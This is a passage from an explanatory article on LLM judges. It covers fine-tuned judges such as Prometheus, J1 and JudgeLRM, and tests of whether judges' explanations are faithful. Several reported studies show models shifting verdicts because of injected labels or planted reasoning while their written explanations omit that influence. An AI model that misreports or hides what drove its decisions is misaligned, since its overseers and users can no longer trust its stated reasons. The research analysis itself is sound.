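Merging worked better than training one model on both kinds of data. With Mixtral 8x7B as the starting model, the merged judge averaged 79.2% accuracy on pairwise tests, compared with 75.3% for the jointly trained judge.

### How close did these judges come to GPT-4?

In the paper introducing Prometheus, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882. The comparison used only 45 responses, none of them involving coding or mathematics. With so few responses, a rough 95% confidence interval for Prometheus's correlation runs from 0.82 to 0.94, so the result doesn't show which judge was better.

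Prometheus also seemed to handle new rubrics well. Its correlation with GPT-4's target scores was 0.861 on rubrics from its training and 0.860 on new ones. But all these test items came from the same process as the training examples. On three outside benchmarks, its correlation with GPT-4's grades was about 0.47, still well above the untrained model's range of −0.02 to 0.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that the outside benchmarks were harder for Prometheus because their requests are short, while the requests in its training were long and detailed.

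The results for Prometheus 2 show how closely the model agreed with human judgement before and after training. The first row of the table gives correlations, and the other rows give accuracy on pairs without ties.

| Test | Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK (scores for chatbot responses) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| HHH Alignment (helpful, honest and harmless responses) | 77.4% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
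| Auto-J Eval (chatbot responses) | 73.5% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench votes | 71.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% |

Training closed more than half of the gap to GPT-4 on the first three tests, but almost none of it on MT-Bench.

### Is a trained judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argued that a fine-tuned judge cannot serve as a general substitute for GPT-4. They ran each of four trained judges on the others' test sets. The fourth judge, Auto-J, had learned both pointwise and pairwise judging. The last column of the table shows correlations on Prometheus's new rubrics, and the other columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched the label.

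| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.38 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.39 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Performance fell most when the format changed. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which had learned to compare pairs of responses, were poor at scoring single ones. Prometheus was poor at comparing pairs. Its pairwise results in the table come from scoring each response separately, and when the researchers asked it to compare two responses directly, it matched only 24.6% of the labels on JudgeLM's test. The judges carried over better between pairwise tests. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM, and Auto-J did better than both.

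The trained judges were also easy to mislead. On the misleading pairs in LLMBar, where the worse response looks more polished, their accuracy ranged from 17% to 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

New instructions also had little effect on the judges. Auto-J was 58.3% accurate at spotting false answers with a prompt about factual accuracy, and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. When the researchers prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both still used their old output format. A user therefore can't rely on rewriting the prompt to give such a judge a new task.

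Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained three models on the same data. The first, Vicuna-7B, wrote out its verdicts. The other two, another version of Vicuna and the much smaller DeBERTa, could only pick a label or score. On JudgeLM's test, the three were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% accurate. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with one another, but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

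This shows that a judge can do well on these tests without being able to write, so a high score on them is weak evidence of more general ability. The failure to follow new instructions is better evidence that the larger judges had lost that ability. This result doesn't prove it, because models that learn from the same labels should give similar verdicts.

The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't show whether training made the judges less flexible, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with. Testing that requires comparing a judge with the same model before training, as in the Prometheus 2 experiments. Training Mixtral only on pointwise scores reduced its average accuracy on pairwise tests from 74.6% to 64.4%, so narrow training can make a judge worse at a task it could already do.

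*Prometheus 2* addresses part of the criticism by Huang and colleagues, though it doesn't mention their study. Merging a pointwise and a pairwise judge gave good results in both formats. The paper still concedes that models trained in one or two formats "lose the flexibility to conduct different evaluations", such as scoring from 1 to 10, ranking five responses or working through a checklist. It also says that GPT-4 and similar models can do all of these with a good prompt.

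### How long does a trained judge stay useful?

A trained judge may also become less accurate when new models produce different responses or people ask new questions. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied both changes in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used two sets of questions with known answers: difficult mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro on subjects from law to physics.

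They divided the models that answered the questions into a weak group, mostly older, and a strong group, mostly newer. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right response in both orders. Random guessing would meet that standard 25% of the time.

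The researchers used example judgements from GPT-4o to train three models as judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The first method trained the judges to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgements. The second, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained them to make correct judgements more probable relative to incorrect ones. The third combined the two.

If *A*(train, test) is the accuracy of a judge trained on one group's responses and tested on another's, the first two measures are

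$$\text{future-proofing} = A(\text{weak}, \text{strong}) - A(\text{weak}, \text{weak})$$

$$\text{backward compatibility} = A(\text{strong}, \text{weak}) - A(\text{weak}, \text{weak})$$

Future-proofing measures how well an old judge performs on responses from stronger models. Backward compatibility measures whether a newly trained judge can replace the old one on older responses. Question generalisation is a judge's accuracy on questions that were not in its training data minus its accuracy on questions that were. The test responses were new in both cases.

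The table gives the range of results in percentage points, calculated from Singh and colleagues' published accuracy scores. The untrained models are the control.

| Measure | Mathematics, trained | Mathematics, untrained | MMLU-Pro, trained | MMLU-Pro, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | −6.2 to −0.9 | −4.7 to −2.7 | −1.8 to −0.1 | −1.4 to −1.3 |
| Backward compatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | – | −0.2 to +1.4 | – |
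| Question generalisation | −10.2 to +0.6 | −1.7 to +0.4 | −4.5 to −1.1 | −1.4 to +0.2 |

Every trained judge was less accurate on the strong models' responses, but the untrained models' accuracy fell about as much. On mathematics, the average drop was 3.6 points with training and 3.5 without. Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges are not future-proof, but accuracy probably fell because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, which would affect any judge.

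The evidence for training judges on up-to-date responses is better. When judging the strong models' responses, judges trained on responses from those models always beat judges trained on the weak models' responses, by 0.3 to 7.6 points on mathematics and 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. They also lost little on older responses, so a developer can usually replace an old judge with a newly trained one.

Singh and colleagues also gave judges trained on weak responses further training on strong ones, which takes fewer resources than training new judges from scratch. They report that this removed most of the advantage of training new judges, but their published scores don't support that claim. On the strong models' responses to unseen mathematics problems, the further training left Ministral-8B at about 55% and raised Mistral-24B from 65% to 66%, while new judges built from the same two models reached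 59% and 70%.

The drop on unseen questions, by contrast, seems to come from training. It occurred in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and the untrained models barely showed it. A judge trained on a question has probably learned something about its correct answer, which helps it judge any new response to that question.

Even so, most of the benefit of training carried over to unseen questions. The next table shows accuracy on the strong models' responses to mathematics problems. The judges in it were trained on strong responses with the combined method.

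| Judge | Untrained, unseen questions | Trained, seen questions | Trained, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 67.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 81.3% | 71.1% |

Mistral-24B had the largest drop, but it was 33 points more accurate on unseen questions than before training. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions will still overestimate its accuracy. The unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the study doesn't show how a mathematics judge would do on legal essays, for example.

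### Training judges to reason

Newer judges learn to reason before they decide, through reinforcement learning. The model judges the same example several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program gives each attempt a reward based on its verdict. In a common version of the method, the program then compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the group's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

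$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more probable and the others less so. If two of four attempts pick the right response and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so *A* is +1 for the correct attempts and −1 for the incorrect ones. Nobody has to write example explanations, but the program doesn't check whether the reasoning was sound.

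#### J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method at Meta. They needed pairs in which one response was known to be better, including for ordinary requests with no single correct answer. For 17,000 real chatbot requests, they made the worse response by having a model answer an altered version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they used an incorrect solution as the worse response. The judge's reward was 1 for picking the better response and 0 otherwise. In a variant meant to reduce position bias, the reward was 1 only if the judge picked the better response with the pair shown in both orders.

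The table compares J1's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the model it was trained from and that of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose reasoning model. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a judge had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | J1-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
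| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

J1 improved on every test, so its training carried over, but the gains varied widely. On PPE Correctness, it gained 12.9 points on the mathematics problems, which resemble some of its training data, and between 4.7 and 6.9 points on the parts that test science, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. It barely improved at predicting human votes. DeepSeek-R1, with no special training as a judge, did better than J1 on every test except RewardBench, which had been used to choose the best version of J1.

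Position bias also remained. On PPE Correctness, swapping the order of the responses changed the smaller J1-Llama-8B's verdict in 37% of pairs, or 29% when the model was trained with the stricter reward.

#### JudgeLRM

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used a more detailed reward for a judge that gives both responses in a pair a score from 1 to 10. Its main parts are:

- 1 point for a correctly formatted reply
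- 2 points for the right winner or a correct tie, and −1.5 otherwise
- 1 point if both scores match the labels exactly, or 0.6 if the winner is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total
- 0.2 points if the winner is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as in the labels

Suppose the labels are 8 and 5. A judge that answers 9 and 5 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8. One that answers 5 and 8 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

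The researchers trained the judge on JudgeLM's data, which GPT-4 had labelled, and also tested it against PandaLM's human labels. They compared it with the same models after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and training | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.6% |
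| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

Reinforcement learning made little difference on the kind of data the judges were trained on, but raised scores by 5 to 7 points on the other test. This suggests that learning to reason carries over better than learning to imitate verdicts. But both tests involve comparing two chatbot responses, so the second test was not a very different task.

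#### DeepSeek's reward model

DeepSeek tried to make the judge more flexible by having it choose its own criteria. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the model reads a request and its responses, writes principles for judging them, criticises each response and gives it a score from 1 to 10. In training, the reward is +1 if the best response gets the highest score or, when there is only one response, if its score matches the label. Otherwise the reward is −1.

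Good principles can make a judge more accurate, but models don't reliably write them. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o was 76.1% accurate without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with principles that had already led to correct verdicts. The smaller Gemma-2-27B was 59.1% accurate without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with those that had led to correct verdicts.

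The trained model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, scored only slightly higher than an ordinary prompted judge on two tests. It scored 64.7% on PPE Preference, compared with the prompted judge's 64.2%, and 59.8% on PPE Correctness, compared with 58.8%. Combining 32 attempts, with a second model to pick out the more reliable ones, raised its scores to 67.2% and 63.2%.

### Trained or prompted?

A trained judge usually does better than the same model before training on new tests in a format it knows, but it often does worse than the strongest general-purpose models. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that specialised judges, including some with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general-purpose models across four benchmarks. The exception was JudgePanel itself, a small trained judge that had the best average rank in its developers' own tests. The paper also reports that judges trained only by reinforcement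 learning did worse than supervised ones of similar size, so the advantage in the JudgeLRM experiment may not be general.

Training can also improve consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that M-Prometheus-3B, a model trained to judge, scored 54% lower on a measure of inconsistency than the general-purpose model of the same size. The improvement appeared in all five kinds of task tested, from factual questions to safety. This result doesn't show that the judge's accuracy also carried over.

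Prompted judges, especially small models, are also more accurate on some tasks than others. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best small general-purpose models were 92% to 97% accurate at judging mathematics, but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Stronger models seem more consistent. In *RankJudge*, which tests judges on multi-turn conversations, the ranking of the 21 judges was broadly the same in every subject area. But the format was always the same, so this is evidence about new subjects, not new kinds of judging.

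A trained judge therefore best suits a large, stable task that closely resembles its training data, while a strong general-purpose model is a safer starting point for anything new. A developer can also combine them. Huang and colleagues had a trained judge assess every item, then sent the half on which it was least confident to GPT-4. They measured confidence by how concentrated the judge's token probabilities were, compared with those of the same model before it was trained as a judge. With JudgeLM as the trained judge, accuracy across four test sets was 69.7% for JudgeLM alone, 77.5% for the combination and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. The combination came close to GPT-4's accuracy for half the fees.

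## Do the explanations show why the verdict was reached?

The best argument for the interpretability of LLM judges is that a written reason is a claim about a text, which anyone who has the text can check. If a judge only gives a summary 2 out of 5, the writer learns only that something was wrong. If the judge adds that the summary gets the day of a meeting wrong, the writer can check the original article. Similarly, a reader can check GPT-4's claim that the better Federal Reserve answer was accurate and find that it wasn't, which a bare "B" wouldn't allow. Human ratings often come without reasons.

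### Which is more transparent, a judge or BLEU?

On the opposite view, BLEU is the transparent method and the LLM judge is the opaque one. Anyone can recompute a BLEU score by hand. Take the sentence that moved a meeting from Friday to Monday and still scored 0.70. The wrong word spoils one of the eleven single words, two of the ten two-word runs, three of the nine three-word runs and four of the eight four-word runs, so

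$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{10}{11} \times \frac{8}{10} \times \frac{6}{9} \times \frac{4}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.70$$

Nothing else affected the score, and changing "Monday" back to "Friday" raises it to 1. An LLM judge's verdict can't be traced in this way. Someone who downloads the model can run it again and will normally get the same verdict under greedy decoding, but no one can work out the reason for the verdict from the billions of calculations involved. The judge's explanation, however well written, is also an output of those calculations rather than a record of them.

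Both views are right, because they concern different kinds of transparency. The arithmetic fully explains why the sentence scored 0.70, but it doesn't show that the wrong day is a serious error. A judge might write "The summary gives the wrong day", which is what the author needs to know, but it may have lowered the score for a different reason.

### Readable, plausible and faithful explanations

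An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, and plausible if it sounds like a good reason for the verdict. It is faithful only if it identifies what actually led to the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition of faithfulness as the match between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. BLEU's arithmetic is faithful by construction, but most readers learn little from it. A judge's explanation is nearly always readable and usually plausible, but its faithfulness has to be tested.

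GPT-4 gave plausible explanations for both of its conflicting verdicts on the answers about Japanese business etiquette, and the details it praised may well have been in the answers. But the order of the answers decided the verdict, and GPT-4 didn't mention the order in either explanation.

A plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that 14 model judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. A plain justification had as much effect as a deliberately persuasive one. The test used only models as judges, so it doesn't measure the effect on people. Still, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warn that convincing but wrong explanations can lead to unsupported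 confidence in a model.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that research on judges has mostly measured plausibility. They use the social-science term "face validity", which means that a measurement looks right. They discuss several studies in which judges explained their verdicts, and none of these tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some did not assess the explanations, while others measured how coherent they were or how much they varied between runs. A few found that writing out reasons brought the judge's scores closer to human scores, but this does not show whether the reasons were faithful.

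The criticism seems fair, although Chehbouni and colleagues don't claim to have covered all the research. It also applies to Zheng and colleagues, whose paper made LLM judges popular. They supported their claim of "explainability" with an example but did not test it.

### Testing judges with false labels

A common way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change something that should not affect the verdict. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention what was altered, the explanation has left out something that influenced the verdict.

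Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of factual questions that Reddit users answered in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They ended each prompt with an invented statement about each response, for example that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. Other statements described the author as a person or an LLM, educated or uneducated, old or young, male or female, and Black or white. The judge had to return the number of the better response and a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the statements between the two responses and ran the judge again.

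The verdict shift rate measures how much the labels moved the verdicts. For the date labels it is

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first wins} \mid \text{first is "new"}) - P(\text{first wins} \mid \text{first is "old"})$$

The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that mention the label. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, gives the figures behind one of the shifts. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points. So at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed with the labels, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so this shift is real, but a shift of a few points could be chance.

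GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its explanations. Neither did Llama 3 70B, whose verdicts shifted by 37 points, or Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose verdicts shifted by 13. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

When judging the stories, all six judges rarely or never mentioned the labels. Each cell in the table gives the shift in points towards the newer story, the educated author or the human author, followed by the acknowledgement rate.

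| Judge | Date: shift, mentions | Education: shift, mentions | Human or LLM: shift, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0% | 8, 1.5% | 16, 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1% | 19, 3% | 7, 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 0% | 35, 6.5% | 45, 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29, 5% | 74, 13% | 25, 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0% | 65, 1.5% | 25, 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0% | 46, 5.5% | 11, 0% |

The acknowledgement rate covers all the explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations left out an influence. But in the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B's shift of 74 points means that the education labels changed at least 74 of its verdicts. Only 26 of its 200 explanations mentioned education, so at least 48 of those changes went unmentioned.

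By the same reasoning, Qwen3-235B's explanations look better on the factual questions. It mentioned the dates in about 114 of 200 explanations, so it may have mentioned them every time they affected the verdict. Preferring the newer answer isn't necessarily a mistake on these questions, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date and the judge can't check every fact. It is much harder to see why a date should affect the quality of a story. If the date did affect the verdict, an explanation that cites it is faithful, whether or not the date is a good reason.

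An explanation may mention a detail that did not influence the verdict. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual verdicts and 25% of Gemma's, although the ethnicity labels had no clear effect on which answer either judge chose. Gender labels had little effect on any judge and did not appear in any judge's explanations.

The reply format may have contributed to the omission. The prompt required the number of the better response first and then a brief reason, so the reason came too late to influence the verdict and had little room for detail. Many LLM judges in practical use follow this format, but the results may not apply to those that write their reasons first.

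### Do newer models explain themselves better?

The six judges date from 2024 and 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from other tasks and is mixed.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences on models' decisions that don't appear in their written reasoning. Five of seven models favoured female candidates in hiring decisions, but their reasoning didn't mention this. The effects were small, around 3% to 5%. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned demographic factors most often.

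Reasoning models can also leave out what influenced them when asked directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three such models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a sentence in each model's private reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice. When the sentence gave an absurd reason, such as a hatred of humans, the share of lists that included the obvious choice fell from over 99% to between 8% and 26%. Asked why Einstein, say, was missing, the models gave the planted reason only 1% to 18% of the time. When the planted reason was more respectable, Qwen3-235B gave it 71% of the time. The set-up is artificial, because the models had not written the planted sentence, but it shows that a model's explanation may omit a reason stated plainly in its reasoning.

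Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report more encouraging results from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the predictions are right a share *a*₀ of the time without the explanation and *a*₁ with it, the gain is

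$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For example, an improvement from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%, because the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

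But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle sounds reasonable, but it can't account for both choices. None of these tasks involved judging texts, so they offer only indirect evidence about judges.

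### When the verdict stays the same but the reasons change

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels can affect a judge's explanation even when they don't change its verdict. They built a collection of 1,000 summaries and used five small open models as judges, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The labels named the source of each summary as either an LLM or older software that picks out sentences. The judges compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

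- no labels
- correct labels
- swapped labels
- placebo labels, which looked credible but said nothing useful
- swapped labels first, followed by the correct ones

In most of the tests, the same LLM had written both summaries, so even the "correct" labels were wrong about one of them. The summaries were paraphrases of each other, which made them very close in quality. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

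The labels had a large effect on the verdicts. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. With labels that credited the first summary to an LLM and the second to the older software, it chose the first in all 1,000. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B also chose the first in all 1,000, up from 550 and 510 without labels. The results for swapped labels are harder to interpret, because the paper describes them in one place as following the labels and in another as resisting them.

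To study the explanations separately, the researchers looked only at pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict with swapped labels as with none. They turned each explanation into a vector and measured the distance between the two versions:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1 - \cos(\text{explanation with labels}, \text{explanation without})}{2}$$

Drift is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Tapwal and colleagues report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. These values are implausibly high for distances, because two unrelated texts would score around 0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score lower than that. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. In that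 case, three-quarters or more of the explanations changed noticeably.

An explanation's wording can change without its meaning moving towards the false label, so Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the side the label favoured or of the other side. It scored 1 if it was closer to the favoured side, 0 if it was closer to the other, and 0.5 if neither. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three judges 0.10 or less. Tapwal and colleagues see this as a sign that some judges adapt their reasons to the label. But all five judges averaged below 0.5, and explanations that lean neither way should average about 0.5 unless one description generally resembles judges' writing more than the other. The study therefore gives good evidence that labels change the verdicts and the wording of explanations, but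 weak evidence that the reasons drift towards a false label.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge works in three steps:

1. It writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. Using only these notes, the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
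3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge writes one sentence to justify it from the notes.

With this method, the labels had almost no effect on verdicts. When the labels credited the first summary to an LLM, Gemma-2-9B declared 925 ties, chose the first summary 39 times and the second 36 times. When the correct labels replaced the swapped ones, the five judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the plain prompt.

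Telling the judge to consider the four criteria, without fixing any evidence, worked much less well. Judges prompted this way changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts when the labels changed. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 48% to 70% of these judges' explanations cited the padding as a merit, compared with 30% to 55% under the plain prompt and 15% to 26% with fixed evidence. A list of criteria may give the judge more ways to justify a preference it already has.

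The remedy's success depends heavily on ties, which made up 82% to 94% of its verdicts when there were no labels. A tie was usually right for these pairs, according to the human checkers. But a judge that called everything a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and the paper doesn't show how often the evidence-first judges recognise a summary that is clearly better. The stricter prompt that Usami and colleagues tested made judges miss real differences. If the irrelevant information is a label, removing it from the prompt is simpler than using the remedy.

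*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes RULERS, a system that fixes the criteria in advance and requires the judge to cite evidence for every score, so that an outsider can audit it. This doesn't guarantee that the cited evidence decided the score, because the judge still selects what to quote and may pick whatever supports the verdict it was already going to give.

A judge can also be given all the evidence and still return a verdict that doesn't fit it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave four judges 150 claims for which the dataset lists evidence on both sides. The judges could answer "conflicting", and the prompt told them not to pick a side in such cases, but they still picked one for 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu separately asked two of the judges whether the evidence was mixed, they answered that it was for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had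 picked a side.

### What does silence prove?

An explanation that omits the label may be incomplete rather than false. GPT-4o may have preferred an answer partly because it was clearer and partly because it was labelled 2025. If it then writes only that the answer was clearer, it has given a real reason but left out another.

Zaman and Srivastava make this argument about models that answer multiple-choice questions. They added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In at least 80% of these cases, its written reasoning didn't mention the hint. But when the researchers replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So the reasoning had some influence on the answer even though it left out the hint.

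They also had the models write many versions of their reasoning. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 versions mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava see this as evidence that much of the silence is a matter of selection. It is less reassuring for someone who reads a single explanation. If each version has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

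$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

Extra versions made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata. The labels in the judge experiments resemble metadata more than a professor's opinion, so the objection is weakest in the case most relevant to judges.

Label tests can show only that something is missing from an explanation. To find out whether a stated reason affected the verdict, researchers need to change what the explanation cites. If an explanation cites a wrong date as the reason a summary lost marks, they can correct only the date and see whether the score rises. Madsen and colleagues propose checks of this kind, in which a model should be unable to reach the same answer once the words it listed as important are removed. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the idea to legal reasoning by changing the law that the model has to use but not the facts. The verdict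 may rightly stay the same if both laws lead to it, so the clearest cases are those in which the correct verdicts differ. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that models can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence.

An incomplete explanation can mislead even if every word of it is true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails both because their assets are over the limit and because they already own a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B explained only that their assets were too high. If the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be refused again. The strongest of the 20 models tested usually named enough reasons to avoid this problem, and asking for every reason helped most of the weaker ones. These decisions followed fixed rules, unlike most judges' verdicts,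 but a developer who corrects the one error a judge mentions may likewise be left with others that lead to the same verdict.

People misreport their reasons too. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. GPT-4 did something very similar with the etiquette answers. This is a good reason not to hold model judges to a standard that people can't meet, but it doesn't make the models' explanations any more faithful. Models are easier to test than people, because researchers can show a model the same pair of answers again with one detail changed, and it won't remember the first time.

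An unfaithful explanation may still contain a claim that someone can check. Suppose a judge rejects a summary because of its position in the prompt, then writes that the summary gives the wrong day for the meeting. The day may still be wrong, in which case the author can correct it. The explanation is then useful feedback on the summary, though it is a poor guide to how the judge will treat the next one.

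## What are the explanations good for?

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't show how the judge reached its verdict. Writing it may make the verdict more accurate. A model can use the criticisms in it to revise the response, and a person can use them to find errors. An explanation may do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, a page of working may help a judge add up a sum but not help a reader who only needs to know which line is wrong.

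### Do written reasons improve the verdict?

Early evidence suggested that they do. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate the SummEval news summaries and a set of chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. They asked for the ratings in four ways and averaged 20 ratings for each text. The table shows the correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities in each collection.

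| What the prompt asked for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A score and nothing else | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating, in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement appeared even when the model gave its rating before the explanation, so something other than the explanation must have helped. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to justify its rating tends to pick one that is easy to justify. But ChatGPT's ratings also improved when the prompt didn't specify the form of the answer, even though it then mostly replied with only a number. Their advice to always ask for an explanation worked for ChatGPT, but the explanation itself accounted for only part of the improvement.

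Later results were mixed. For JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues told nine models to think step by step before answering, and found no systematic gain. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation with human ratings of English-to-German translations rose from 0.08 to 0.18, but Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with experts' labels for the safety of chatbot replies fell from a kappa of −0.13 to −0.26.

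Asking a judge for its score before its explanation sometimes works better. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a project that needed scores for hundreds of thousands of short texts. The judge, OLMo2-32B, agreed better with people when it gave the score first. Because the researchers wanted only the scores, this order also cut the output from about 150 tokens per text to 10.

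#### How reasons can blur a score

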